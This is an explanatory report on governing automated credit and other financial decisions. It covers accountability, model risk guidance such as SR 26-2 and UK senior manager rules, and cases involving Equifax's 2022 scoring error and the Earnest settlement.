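# Governing automated decisions in financial products: who owns them, when a person must review them, and what to do with unanticipated results

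## What is an automated decision in a financial product, and what already governs the model behind it?

An automated decision in a financial product is an action that a firm's computer system takes on a customer or an account without a person judging the case first. For example, a lender's website refuses a loan within seconds of the application, a bank's payment system blocks a card at the till, or an insurer's site quotes a price to insure a car that no employee has looked at. Most such actions rely on a model, a quantitative method that turns input data into an estimate, such as the probability that a borrower will default. A decision rule, made up of cut-offs and policies, then turns the estimate into an action.

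The practice is older than the current interest in AI. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, gave its examiners guidance on credit-scoring models in 1997. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) rescinded that guidance in April 2026. Many firms now use machine learning, where software fits the model to past cases. The most common type in British finance is gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees into one prediction. It made up 32% of the AI uses reported in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms that the Bank ran with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA).

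Whatever the technique, a firm that launches such a system must decide who is accountable for the system's decisions, which cases a person should review, and what to do about unanticipated results. Bank supervisors have written a good deal about models but much less about these three questions.

### From an application to an action

An applicant to an online lender enters her income, her rent and the amount she wants to borrow, and the lender gets her repayment history from a credit bureau. From these inputs, the lender's model calculates a single number, a 7% probability that she will default.

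The lender turns that number into a decision by applying its policy rules and then a cut-off. The policy rules apply whatever the score, and might rule out loans to anyone under 18 or anyone whose identity the lender cannot confirm. If the cut-off is 10%, she is below it and gets an offer. If it is 5%, she is refused, even though the data and the model are the same. People at the lender choose the cut-off based on how much risk it wants to carry and what a bad loan costs it, so it is imprecise to say that the model turned her down.

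Decisions in other products have the same parts. A fraud model estimates the probability that a payment is fraudulent, and the bank chooses the level at which to block it. That level also determines how many honest customers have a payment blocked for each fraud the bank stops. In insurance, the model estimates the expected cost of claims and the insurer adds expenses and a margin, so the resulting action is a price rather than a yes or no.

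For the lender, a few figures are enough to work out where a cut-off could go. It receives 10,000 applications a month. It earns $600 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses $5,400 on a loan that ends in default. If p is the probability of default, the expected profit on one loan is

(1 − p) × $600 − p × $5,400 = $600 − $6,000p

and this is zero when p = 600 / 6,000, or 10%. In plainer terms, nine repaid loans earn $5,400, which is what the tenth costs if it fails. Each extra percentage point of risk takes $60 off the expected profit. The applicant at 7% is worth $180 to the lender, and an applicant at 15% would cost it $300.

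A change in the business can move the break-even probability even if the model stays the same. Suppose higher funding costs cut the profit on a repaid loan from $600 to $400. The break-even probability falls to 400 / 5,800, or about 6.9%, so the applicant at 7% is now just above it. A lender can also set a cut-off without realizing it. Software that outputs only "default" or "no default" often uses a cut-off of 50%. Even at the original $600 profit, a lender that approved everyone up to that cut-off would expect to lose $2,400 on each loan at the cut-off.

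This simplified calculation assumes that a refusal costs nothing and that every default causes the same loss, and it leaves out the cost of handling applications. Most importantly, it assumes the 7% is correct.

### How banks manage the risk of a wrong model

If the true figure for that applicant is 14%, the lender expects to earn $180 on her but should expect to lose $240. Model risk is the possible harm from decisions based on a model that is wrong or wrongly used. *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly by the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), describes the routines for containing it. The agencies define model risk more narrowly, as the potential for adverse *financial* consequences.

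Development starts with a written statement of purpose, which for the lender might be "estimate the probability that an online applicant for a personal loan will default". This statement guides the choice of data, method and tests. The developers then test the model on loans kept out of the training data (an out-of-sample test) and on loans from a different period (an out-of-time test). The out-of-time test is usually harder to pass because the economy and the applicants have changed between the two periods.

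Validation tests whether the model works as intended and identifies its limits. Reviewers assess its conceptual soundness by examining the design, the assumptions and the choice of data. The agencies accept that, for some models, measures of interpretability or a comparison with other models may be more practical than a study of the theory. Validation also includes outcomes analysis, which compares estimates with actual results. If the lender made 500 loans with an estimated 8% chance of default, about 40 should default, and 75 defaults would point to a serious fault. The lender can make this comparison only for loans it made, and only after borrowers have had time to fall behind.

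Firms normally validate a model before first using it. The agencies allow an exception for an urgent business need, but the firm should then tell the people concerned about the model's limitations and consider restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. For example, the lender could use an unvalidated model for 500 applications a month and the old one for the other 9,500.

Monitoring then continues while the model is in use, since products, customers and markets change. If performance declines, the firm can apply an overlay to the output (a manual correction, such as adding two points to every estimate), recalibrate the model or build a new one. An inventory records the models in use and under development, with enough detail to understand the risk of each model and of all of them together. The combined risk is easy to miss. For example, if the lender's default and fraud models use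 the same bureau feed, a fault in the feed corrupts both.

Model governance also includes effective challenge and internal audit. Effective challenge is critical review by experts who have the skill to find faults, enough independence to be objective and enough standing in the firm to get the model changed. Standing is perhaps the most likely of these to be missing. A validator who finds an error but cannot delay the launch has not provided effective challenge. Internal auditors check whether the people responsible for validating the model did so rigorously, but do not validate it again themselves.

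Firms do not apply all of this equally to every model. The agencies tie the effort to materiality, which combines a model's exposure (how much business depends on its output) with its purpose. The lender's default model is used on all 10,000 applications a month, so it belongs at the top of the scale. A model that forecasts help-desk calls probably needs only an inventory entry and light monitoring. Materiality does not capture every risk, however. A sound model can produce wrong estimates when it is used for a purpose it wasn't built for, as could happen if the lender used its personal-loan model to set credit-card limits.

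### What changed in the United States in 2026

The Federal Reserve and the OCC issued SR 11-7, their guidance on model risk management, on 4 April 2011, and the FDIC adopted it in June 2017. It was the reference point for American banks until 17 April 2026, when the three agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, which the OCC published as Bulletin 2026-13. At the same time, the OCC withdrew its handbook booklet on model risk management and a 2021 statement on models that banks use against money laundering.

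The agencies now define a model narrowly, as a "complex quantitative method, system, or approach" that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. The definition excludes simple arithmetic of the kind found in spreadsheets and deterministic rule-based processes with no such theory behind their design or use. The agencies also left generative and agentic AI out of scope.

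The guidance plainly covers the machine-learning model that produced the 7%. It is less clear whether the guidance covers the rules that decide the application, where the lender has the most choice. "Approve if below 10%" is a deterministic rule, so on a literal reading it is not a model. But the break-even calculation behind it uses economic reasoning, and the agencies count decisions based on model output as a source of model risk, so a reviewer looking at how the lender uses its model could hardly ignore the cut-off. A policy rule such as a minimum age doesn't even have a theory behind it.

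The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banking organizations with more than $30 billion in total assets. The lender is far smaller. Even if it approved every application and each loan were $10,000, it would lend $1.2 billion a year. The agencies say the guidance may also be relevant to a smaller bank with significant exposure to model risk because it runs many models, its models are complex, or its activities go beyond traditional community banking. A small bank that decides all its loans by machine learning would probably fit this description. The guidance does not cover an online lender that is not a banking organization, though such a lender may well find the routines worth copying.

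The agencies state that SR 26-2 sets no enforceable standards and that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". According to a footnote, supervisors may still act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices, that stem from poor management of model risk. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) makes the same qualification by saying that non-compliance "alone" will not result in criticism.

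### When an examiner can still object

How much the footnote matters depends on a rule that the OCC and the FDIC finalized on 27 August 2026. It took effect on 2 November, according to Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026). A matter requiring attention, or MRA, is one of the main tools American bank examiners use to identify a deficient practice. Before this rule, each agency applied its own standard, which was often unpublished. The OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026) sets out the new tests, which are roughly as follows.

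| What the agency can issue | What it has to show | What follows for the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement action for an unsafe or unsound practice | A practice contrary to generally accepted standards of prudent operation that has materially harmed the bank's financial condition, or is likely to if it continues | The bank must meet the terms of the action |
| MRA | A practice contrary to those standards that has done such harm or "could reasonably be expected to"; or an actual violation of a banking or banking-related law | The bank must remedy the problem |
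| Other violation | A violation of law that the agency has not put into an MRA or an enforcement action | The agency may require a remedy |
| Supervisory observation | A weakness that falls short of an MRA | No duty to respond |

A material risk of loss to the federal deposit insurance fund counts, as does harm to the bank itself. Damage to the bank's reputation counts only if it affects the bank's finances.

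Suppose the lender is a national bank and an OCC examiner finds that nobody validated its default model. Before April the examiner could have cited SR 11-7, but a departure from guidance is no longer enough. The examiner must now argue that running an unvalidated credit model is contrary to generally accepted standards of prudent operation and could reasonably be expected to cause the bank material financial harm. It is unclear whether SR 26-2 can serve as evidence of those standards, since the same agencies have declared it unenforceable. Without that argument or a violation of law, the examiner can only make an observation. Morgan Lewis' *OCC, FDIC Finalize New Bank Supervision Standards* (2026) explains that the bank does not have to act on an observation or show it to its board.

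The agencies made the change because they want examiners and banks to put material financial risks ahead of concerns about policies, process and documentation. This reasoning has some merit, since a thick validation file is little evidence that a model works. But faults in automated decisions often appear first in the process, months before any borrower defaults. Examiners still have some room to act early under the words "reasonably be expected to", and the agencies lower the threshold for material harm as a bank's size and complexity increase its risk.

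The test also makes mistaken approvals far easier to find than mistaken refusals that cost the lender the same amount, because the examiner is looking for harm to the bank's financial condition. Suppose the model underestimates risk and the lender approves 1,000 applicants a month whose true probability of default is 15%. The lender should expect to lose $300 on each, or $300,000 a month, and the losses will appear in its accounts. If the model instead overestimates risk and the lender refuses 1,000 applicants a month whose true probability of default is 5%, it also gives up $300,000 a month, at $300 each. But its accounts show no loss, and 950 people who would have repaid go without a loan.

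For the second, the examiner would probably have to rely on the other part of the test, a violation of law. The FDIC has narrowed that part too in its consumer examinations. According to National Law Review's *FDIC Shifts Consumer Compliance Exams Toward Legal Violations and Consumer Harm* (2026), from 2027 the agency will generally reserve MRAs for substantive violations, such as systemic ones or those with more than minimal adverse effects on consumers or the institution. A fault in a model could quickly meet that description, because the system repeats it on every similar applicant, but a mistaken refusal that breaks no law would still not qualify.

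The Federal Reserve did not join the August rule. Morgan Lewis expects little practical conflict for now, because the Federal Reserve usually defers to a bank's primary supervisor when it regulates the holding company, and because it too told examiners, in an April 2026 statement, to put material financial risks first.

Other countries have their own guidance on model risk, so a lender that operates in several countries cannot assume that what satisfies an American examiner will satisfy regulators elsewhere. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, set out its model risk management principles for banks in 2023 in supervisory statement SS1/23. Crowdfund Insider's *Bank of England and PRA Set Out Roadmap for Responsible AI Adoption* (April 2026) describes the principles as technology-neutral but written with AI in mind, and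 reports that the regulator planned refinements during 2026. Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions covers model risk in its Guideline E-23.

### How common automated decisions are

The best figures come from the UK, where 75% of firms in the Bank of England's 2024 survey were using AI. Firms reported that 55% of their AI use cases involved some degree of automated decision-making. Of those, 24% were semi-autonomous, meaning the system makes a range of decisions by itself and a person oversees the critical or ambiguous ones. Taken literally, that is about 13% of all use cases. Only 2% were fully autonomous.

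The survey's figures could understate how often machines decide alone. If the online lender let its system decide clear cases and sent doubtful ones to an underwriter, its model would count as semi-autonomous, even though a person might never look at most applicants' files. The survey also counts use cases rather than decisions, so a lending model that handles 10,000 applications a month counts the same as a tool that sorts the office post. Firms rated 62% of use cases as low in materiality and 16% as high. The high-materiality cases were most common in general insurance, risk and compliance, and retail banking.

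The two authorities published their next survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), on 26 October 2026. Adoption had risen to 86% of 196 respondents. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) advises caution in interpreting the rise, because the mix of firms and the scope of the questions had both changed, and most of the detailed findings draw on only 105 full responses. Of those firms, 80% had deployed AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks, but mostly to support decisions that people make and execute. Only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. The 2% figure from 2024 was a share of use cases, not firms, so the matching numbers don't show that the level of autonomy has stayed the same.

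Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that fewer than 10% of respondents expected agents to take high-impact decisions, such as approving customer outcomes or initiating payments, even with planned deployments included. The figure covers only agents, and a conventional credit model with a cut-off can approve customers without being an agent.

In the 2026 survey, human approval and review before deployment were widespread, but the model risk management routines of ongoing monitoring and periodic review were significantly less common. Outside suppliers provided 53% of the high-materiality systems, and 77% of firms relied on deep technical understanding for systems they had built themselves, compared with 24% for systems they had bought. SR 26-2 applies the same principles, including validation, to a vendor's model as to a bank's own, even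 if the vendor does not share its code and data. These figures suggest that many firms would struggle to apply those principles to the high-materiality models they buy.

### What the guidance leaves to the firm

A bank could follow SR 26-2 closely and still not know who owns its decisions. The agencies recommend that it name the individuals responsible for key activities "from development through validation and ongoing monitoring", but these are all work on the model. The list need not include the person who chose the 10% cut-off and would have to explain it to a refused applicant. In the Bank of England's 2024 survey, 72% of firms placed accountability for AI use cases and their outputs with executive leadership, 64% with developers and data scientists, and 57% with business users. Most firms named three or more accountable persons or bodies, so these answers overlap.

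The agencies also don't address which individual cases a person should review before the firm acts. Their closest advice is to supplement model output with "complementary analysis and information". The lender would be equally in line with the guidance whether it sent every estimate between 8% and 12% to an underwriter or sent none.

For unanticipated results, the agencies suggest procedures for responding to issues, and they list overlays, adjustment and redevelopment as remedies for a model that no longer performs. Those remedies help future applicants, but they do not settle who may switch the model off outside working hours, what replaces it in the meantime, or what the lender owes to people it has already refused. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* summarizes FCA findings from October 2026 that some firms had deployed AI tools before setting up clear governance. When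 risks emerged, staff had no clear route for escalating them or for challenging a decision, and the arrangements that firms added afterwards left gaps in accountability.

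## Who owns an automated decision?

The "owner" of an automated decision at a lender can mean four different things. The model owner is responsible for the estimate, and has to show that about 7% of applicants given a 7% chance of default do default. The decision owner is responsible for what the lender does with that estimate, including the 10% cut-off and the policy rules. Someone should also own the outcome for the customer, which means finding out what happened to the people the lender approved or refused and correcting mistakes. Legal liability is separate because it usually falls on the lender as a company, whichever employee made the mistake.

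A decision can cause harm that none of these owners is assigned to catch, even when each of them does their job well. Suppose the lender's product team has a sales target and raises the cut-off from 10% to 12%. This brings in 600 more borrowers a month, with an average default probability of 11%. The lender should expect to lose $60 on each, or $36,000 a month. About 66 of the 600 will default, as the model predicted, so the model owner's accuracy report shows nothing wrong. The product team's report shows 600 extra sales. The loss appears in the accounts months later, combined with the results of every other loan. Nobody is responsible for reading the two reports together or for finding out how the loans affected the 66 borrowers who defaulted.

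Policy rules can be even harder to trace to an owner. Suppose the lender refuses anyone who has lived at their address for less than a year, under a rule a former employee wrote for an earlier product. The rule turns away 400 applicants a month whose average probability of default is 6%. They would have been worth $240 each, or $96,000 a month. If the rule runs before the model, the model owner never sees these applicants, and the product team may assume the risk department wanted the rule.

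### Dividing the tasks at one lender

The lender can close most of these gaps by assigning specific tasks instead of naming one owner for the whole decision. One workable allocation follows.

| Task | Who does it | Limit or check |
|---|---|---|
| Set the cut-off | Head of lending, as decision owner | Must stay within a range that the chief risk officer sets, such as 8% to 10% |
| Approve a change to the model or a policy rule | Chief risk officer | Needs a report from a validator who did not work on the change |
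| Sign an override | Senior underwriter with no sales target | Records a reason, and the chief risk officer reviews the pattern each month |
| Stop the model | Risk manager on duty, at any hour | Only the chief risk officer can restart it |
| Answer a complaint | Head of customer outcomes | Can see which rule caused a refusal and can reverse it |

The model owner maintains the model, reports on its performance and proposes changes, but is not responsible for any of these five tasks. The choices in the table depend on how much risk the lender wants and how it treats customers, and a data scientist has no special authority over either.

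More people can stop the model than restart it because stopping a sound model usually does less harm than leaving a faulty one running. The lender receives about 330 applications a day. A needless one-day stop delays those applications, while a faulty model could make up to 330 wrong decisions in that time. The head of customer outcomes needs the power to reverse a refusal because, without it, her staff can do little more than repeat the software's explanation.

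A lender with a dozen employees will have to give several of these tasks to the same person. Most combinations are tolerable, but the person who sets the cut-off should not also set its range or sign overrides, because she could then get around her own limits.

### Named roles and conflicts of interest in SR 26-2

American bank supervisors support part of this allocation. In SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve and the other two agencies recommend clear roles with "well-defined accountability". They extend this to conflicts of interest, such as mismatched incentives between the people who develop models and the people who validate them.

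The head of lending can have a stronger conflict than either group. If she earns a bonus of $20 a loan, moving the cut-off to 12% earns her $12,000 a month and costs the lender $36,000. The agencies' reasoning applies to her too, although they do not discuss cut-offs. They note that business managers, such as those on the product team, may question a model's methods or assumptions when its results are unexpected, but they do not give anyone the job of questioning the product team.

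The previous guidance from the Federal Reserve and the OCC, SR 11-7, was more specific about ownership. It described a model owner who was accountable for a model's use and performance, and it gave separate duties to the board and senior management. The 2026 text includes no model owner and no duties for a bank's board. A bank can keep both, and one that relied on SR 11-7 to establish who was accountable for a model's use would be wise to specify this in its own policy.

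### Personal accountability in the UK

British law makes named individuals at financial firms accountable. Parliament created the Senior Managers and Certification Regime after the 2008 financial crisis, when regulators had struggled to hold senior bankers responsible for failures at their banks. The regime has applied to banks since March 2016 and to most other firms that the FCA regulates since December 2019. Regulators approve people for the most senior roles, and each senior manager has a Statement of Responsibilities that sets out which parts of the business they answer for.

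The law firm Addleshaw Goddard describes two grounds on which the FCA or the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) can act against a senior manager. They can act if the manager's company broke a rule in the area the manager is responsible for, and the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or stop it. They can also act if the manager broke the regulators' conduct rules, which require managers to take reasonable steps to ensure that their part of the business is controlled effectively and complies with regulatory requirements. Where the FCA's Consumer Duty applies, the conduct rules also require managers to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers.

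A manager is therefore not liable merely because a model failed. Suppose the online lender operated in the UK and its model wrongly refused 1,000 applicants in breach of the rules. The head of lending would have a good defence if she had read the validation report, asked about its caveats and acted on the first warning, but not if she had launched the model before validation because she needed the sales.

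The case of TSB, a British bank, gives some idea of what regulators expect. In 2018 TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new platform built by SABIS, a company in the same group. The platform malfunctioned, and many customers could not use their accounts. In April 2023 the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, £81,620. It found that he had not taken reasonable steps to ensure that TSB managed the outsourcing properly, and that TSB had too little assurance that SABIS was ready. The PRA and the FCA had already fined TSB itself £48.65 million. The case did not involve machine learning, but a manager who accepts a vendor's assurances about a model without checking them would be in much the same position as Abarca.

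Neither regulator has created a senior manager role for AI. According to Addleshaw Goddard, both consider their existing frameworks capable of covering AI-related conduct and risk, so responsibility for a model normally falls to the manager of the business that uses it. In SS1/23, however, the PRA also expects a bank to make a senior manager accountable for its framework for managing model risk. If that manager does not also run lending, it may still be unclear which of the two managers owns an automated lending decision, because one answers for models and the other for loans.

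### Why the Mills Review left the regime in place

In January 2026 the FCA launched a review, led by Sheldon Mills, an FCA executive director, of how AI could change retail financial services by 2030 and beyond. The FCA published the review's seven recommendations on 6 July in *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026). None would replace the senior managers regime. According to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* (2026), no firm that took part argued for changing the accountability model, though many were working out how to comply with it as their use of AI changed.

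Firms had taken a similar view three years earlier. In the Bank of England's *FS2/23* (2023), which summarizes responses to a discussion paper on AI, respondents said that existing governance structures and the senior managers regime were sufficient to address AI risks. This consistency is good evidence that firms find the regime acceptable, but weaker evidence that it protects customers, because customers were not the ones responding. In a consumer study that the FCA published alongside the Mills Review, 67% of respondents were concerned about a lack of protection if something went wrong.

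Mills also argued for personal accountability. Firms racing to adopt AI could put growth above everything else and accept regulatory fines as a business expense. If a practice earns a firm £5 million and the likely fine is £2 million, shareholders still profit. But a manager who could lose her career over the practice has a personal reason to avoid it. This argument depends on managers believing that regulators will act against them personally, and that belief depends partly on how often regulators do so.

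The review did find the regime unclear in places. Mills recommended that the FCA clarify how senior managers can demonstrate reasonable steps and how firms should exercise accountability across interconnected systems. He also recommended that the FCA and the PRA support better ways of managing model risk where it affects conduct, meaning how a firm treats its customers. That recommendation addresses the possibility that an accurate model can still lead to poor outcomes, which the lender overlooked with its 66 borrowers.

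### What the FCA found in October 2026

The FCA's first substantial response was its set of good practices and areas for improvement, published on 19 October 2026. The set contains 20 brief case studies, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026). They apply to AI that a firm builds, buys, finds embedded in another system, or gives to staff to support their decisions. The FCA says the examples are illustrative and create no new requirements, and it plans to update them.

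Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) describes how the FCA divides responsibility within a firm. The board sets the AI strategy and risk appetite, and receives regular information on outcomes. The FCA considers it good practice for senior managers to own the risks of AI in their business areas from the design stage. Control functions such as compliance and internal audit should have the expertise to challenge a system and the authority to intervene. A firm should be able to explain who oversees each model day to day and who is ultimately accountable for using it.

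For the online lender, this would mean naming the head of lending as the default model's owner before launch and giving the risk manager authority to stop it. Many firms seem to fall short of this. The Paypers (2026) reports that the FCA thinks many are still under-investing in governance and found that some had not adapted their monitoring as their systems changed. The National Law Review adds that some had no formal process for testing, challenging and approving uses of AI, which left gaps in their documentation and in what an auditor could check. These findings come from the FCA's own contact with firms, and the summaries do not include the number of firms with each problem.

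In one of the better examples, a firm set up an independent ethics panel to review proposed uses before deployment. A panel can catch a bad idea that a sales team has convinced itself is good. But a manager can also cite the panel's approval later to defend a decision, so the firm should state whether the panel advises or decides.

### The objection that a gap remains

Lawyers and industry groups have complained about the regime's uncertainty before and after the FCA's publication. In January 2026, Davidson (2026) reported in *FCA Urged To Clarify AI Rules For Senior Managers* that legal experts had called on the FCA to close gaps in its rules that could leave senior managers liable for AI failings. In November, Rundle (2026) argued in *AI exposes senior management accountability gap* that the FCA's findings did little to clarify what regulators expect. Rundle is a partner at BCLP, a law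 firm with an obvious interest in the question.

Part of the disagreement is about how much a manager must understand. HCR Law's *FCA's AI regulation of industry impacts* (2026) reports the argument that it is unduly burdensome to hold managers accountable for AI systems they do not fully understand. The FCA considers it reasonable to expect some understanding. Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026) notes that by October the FCA had made clear that managers need not become technical specialists, provided they understand the risks well enough for effective oversight.

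This seems a defensible standard for a credit model. The head of lending needs to know that the lender trained its model on borrowers it had previously approved, that the model has never been used in a recession, and that much of its information comes from one credit bureau. Someone can explain each of these facts in a few minutes, and she does not need to know how gradient boosting works. The standard is harder to apply when nobody at the firm, including the developers, can explain why the model treats two similar applicants differently.

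The phrase "accountability gap" can refer to two different problems. Managers worry that a regulator will punish them for not taking steps that nobody told them were necessary. Customers may be harmed by the system without any individual answering for it, because everyone took reasonable steps. Suppose an error in credit bureau data causes a lender to refuse 950 people who would have repaid. The head of lending relied on a competent validator, who relied on the bureau's testing, and neither had reason to doubt the work they relied on. The regulator might find nobody personally at fault, though the company could still owe the applicants redress.

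Clearer guidance helps with the managers' problem but could make the customers' problem worse. If the FCA published a complete list of reasonable steps, managers would have a strong incentive to do only what was on it. Industry is divided on how far guidance should go. TheCityUK, a trade body for financial and professional services, told the Mills Review that some members wanted non-binding examples based on realistic scenarios, while others wanted any clarification to be based on clearly defined problems supported by evidence.

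### Many hands and the moral crumple zone

The customers' problem is an example of what Dennis Thompson, a political theorist, called the "problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). When many officials contribute to a decision, it can be hard to find anyone responsible for the result, even if it is plainly wrong. Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). She added that people tend to blame the computer, and that software companies claim ownership of their programs while refusing liability for what the programs do.

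Many people contribute to the online lender's refusal of an applicant. A bureau employee defines a variable, a data scientist includes it, a validator accepts it, the head of lending picks a cut-off and an engineer puts the system into use. None of them personally refused the applicant, and each could truthfully say that the refusal would not have happened without several other people's choices.

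An organization can also make the opposite mistake and place all the blame on one person who had little control. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compared that person to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. She argued that the human operator nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame when it fails, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the pilots mishandled the aircraft. Public accounts concentrated on the pilots' errors, but Elish drew attention to the automation, which had left pilots with less practice at flying by hand and then returned control to them in an emergency.

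At the lender, the underwriter is the most likely crumple zone. Suppose she has three minutes for each application the system refers to her, sees only the score, and approves a loan that goes badly wrong. Her signature is on the file, although someone else decided how long she would have, what she would see and which cases would reach her.

*Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (Zetzsche, Arner, Buckley and colleagues, 2020) argues that outside regulators will struggle to supervise models that even the firm using them finds hard to understand. It proposes that the law make particular people inside the firm responsible for these models, and not accept "the model is a black box" as a defence. Managers who cannot use that defence have good reason to insist on tests, or to refuse to launch a model that nobody can explain to them.

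### Does naming one person solve the problem?

Naming a senior manager before launch differs from finding a junior one afterwards because the senior manager knows in advance that she will have to answer, and she can delay the launch, hire a validator or choose a simpler model. There is some evidence that this changes behaviour. When the PRA evaluated the senior managers regime in 2020, about 95% of the firms surveyed said the regime was having a positive effect on individuals' conduct. However, the firms were describing themselves to their own regulator, and the survey was not about AI.

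The proposal is weakest where the named person has responsibility without control. Suppose the lender buys its model from a vendor that will not disclose the inputs, and the chief executive has promised investors a launch in March. The head of lending is named as the owner, but she cannot see the inputs or postpone the launch. If the model fails, she is responsible for something she could not control, as the underwriter was. Whether she took reasonable steps would then depend on what she asked for and whether she put her objections in writing. That record may protect her, but it does not help the applicants.

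Personal liability can also lead managers to take the wrong precautions. A worried manager might add a human reviewer to every refusal because a reviewer is easy to show to a regulator. According to Lewis Silkin, the FCA has warned that manual review can create false comfort while the underlying problem remains. At worst, the manager protects herself by leaving a subordinate to take the blame when the system fails.

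Naming one person ensures that somebody has the job, but that person also needs enough information and authority to do it, so a firm should check for both before naming anyone. The lender's head of lending, for example, needs monthly figures on refusals, defaults and complaints for each policy rule, the right to see a vendor's test results, and the power to postpone a launch without asking the sales director. If the firm cannot give her these, it should name someone more senior who already has them. The firm still needs the table of tasks, because one accountable manager cannot sign every override or be available whenever the model fails.

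### When another company supplies the model

A vendor can own a model as property, but the lender remains responsible for every decision it makes with that model. According to the National Law Review, the FCA told firms in October that they remain accountable for AI services they outsource, yet some had relied on vendors' assurances without testing them. One supplier effectively had the power to stop the model underlying a firm's product. When it retired the model, the firm had no replacement and had to redesign the product.

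Contracts can return some of that control to the lender. Mondaq reports that the FCA suggests firms strengthen their rights to receive notice of model changes. The lender could also ask for test results on its own applicants and the right to keep using the previous version for, say, 90 days. Under an indemnity, the vendor promises to cover certain losses from a failure, but the lender remains responsible to the customer and the regulator. The indemnity is also worth little if the vendor is a small company with $2 million in the bank.

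Banks often change the models they get from vendors, which complicates ownership. SR 26-2, from the Federal Reserve and the other agencies, recommends that a bank document, justify and evaluate these changes as part of validation. Without that record, the bank and the vendor can each blame the other's work for a failure. The EU's AI Act takes a more formal approach and gives separate duties to the provider of a system and the firm that deploys it.

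Partnerships between banks and financial technology companies (fintechs) divide the work further. Typically the fintech finds the customers and runs the model, while the bank makes the loans under its own licence. Suppose the online lender is the fintech in such a partnership, and the bank pays it $150 a loan and keeps the credit losses. Raising the cut-off to 12% earns the fintech an extra $90,000 a month, but the bank loses $36,000 on the same loans even before it pays those fees. If the fintech buys the loans soon after the bank makes them, as many do, it carries the losses instead and has more reason to be careful.

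The two companies therefore need one shared ownership table, with a person and their employer named in each row. The bank should own the cut-off and the power to stop, because it is the legal lender. But both companies can be liable for discrimination in the same loan, because the US rules on equal credit opportunity define a creditor to include anyone who regularly takes part in credit decisions, including setting the terms.

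### Equifax's wrong scores, 2022

A lender usually has even less control over a credit bureau than over a vendor. Between 17 March and 6 April 2022, Equifax, one of the three large American credit bureaus, sent lenders incorrect credit scores for some consumers. On 2 August 2022, the company publicly attributed the errors to a coding issue on an older server that it planned to replace. The code could miscalculate some inputs to its scoring models, such as the age of a person's oldest account. The underlying credit reports did not change, so a consumer who checked her report would not have found the error.

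Equifax stated that scores shifted by 25 points or more for fewer than 300,000 consumers, and that only a small number of them may have received a different credit decision. The second claim is difficult to assess from outside, because Equifax did not make the lending decisions. A 25-point shift can change a decision. On a scorecard where each 40-point drop doubles the odds of default, losing 25 points would raise the estimated probability of default for the online lender's applicant from 7% to about 10.4%. The lender would then refuse her under its 10% cut-off, even though its own model and rules had no fault. A Florida woman sued Equifax after a lender refused her a car loan, alleging that her score had been 130 points too low.

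American law shows how ownership is divided when a lender relies on a credit bureau's score. A lender that refuses someone because of a credit report must name the bureau and state that the bureau did not make the decision and cannot explain it. If the score is wrong, the lender can explain its decision without knowing about the error, while the bureau can discover the error but does not know which decisions depended on it. They can find the people who were harmed only by working together, and the applicant has no way to make them do so.

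The main official penalty came in January 2025, when the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau ordered Equifax to pay $15 million. The order dealt largely with how Equifax investigated consumers' disputes over their reports but also covered the faulty scores, so it is impossible to say how much of the penalty was for the 2022 error. The money went to the Bureau's general fund for victims of consumer financial violations, and people whose scores had been wrong received no automatic payment. A borrower who accepted a more expensive loan that April may well have paid the extra cost herself.

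The online lender could have limited the consequences of Equifax's error, though it could not have prevented the error itself. Someone has to own the bureau feed, with a contractual right to prompt notice of errors and a record of the score used for each applicant. With that record, the head of customer outcomes could rerun three weeks of applications as soon as corrected scores arrived. At 10,000 applications a month, that is about 7,000 files, which a computer could sort in minutes.

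### Massachusetts and Earnest Operations, 2025

The alleged faults at Earnest Operations, a student-loan company, were in its own model and rules. In July 2025 Andrea Joy Campbell, the Attorney General of Massachusetts, announced a $2.5 million settlement with the company over its automated underwriting. The settlement document, an assurance of discontinuance, records the state's allegations, but no court ruled on them.

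According to the Attorney General, Earnest's model for refinancing student loans used the average default rate of former students at the applicant's college. Two applicants with the same income and repayment record could therefore get different results because of where they had studied. The state alleged that this disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants in both approvals and loan terms, and that Earnest had not tested its models for such effects. A model owner responsible only for accuracy would have little reason to object to the variable, since a college's default rate may help predict whether an applicant will default. The complaint was about the outcome for customers, which apparently nobody at Earnest was responsible for measuring.

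Until 2023, Earnest also automatically refused applicants who lacked at least a green card. The state called this a knockout rule and said it created a risk of discrimination by national origin. A firm that inventoried only its models could easily leave out such a rule, because it is a policy rather than an estimate. The Attorney General also alleged that Earnest had trained models on arbitrary, discretionary decisions by its staff, and that some refusal notices gave inaccurate reasons. If an underwriter's unexplained choices become training data, the model repeats them for later applicants, and those decisions are no longer recorded under the underwriter's name.

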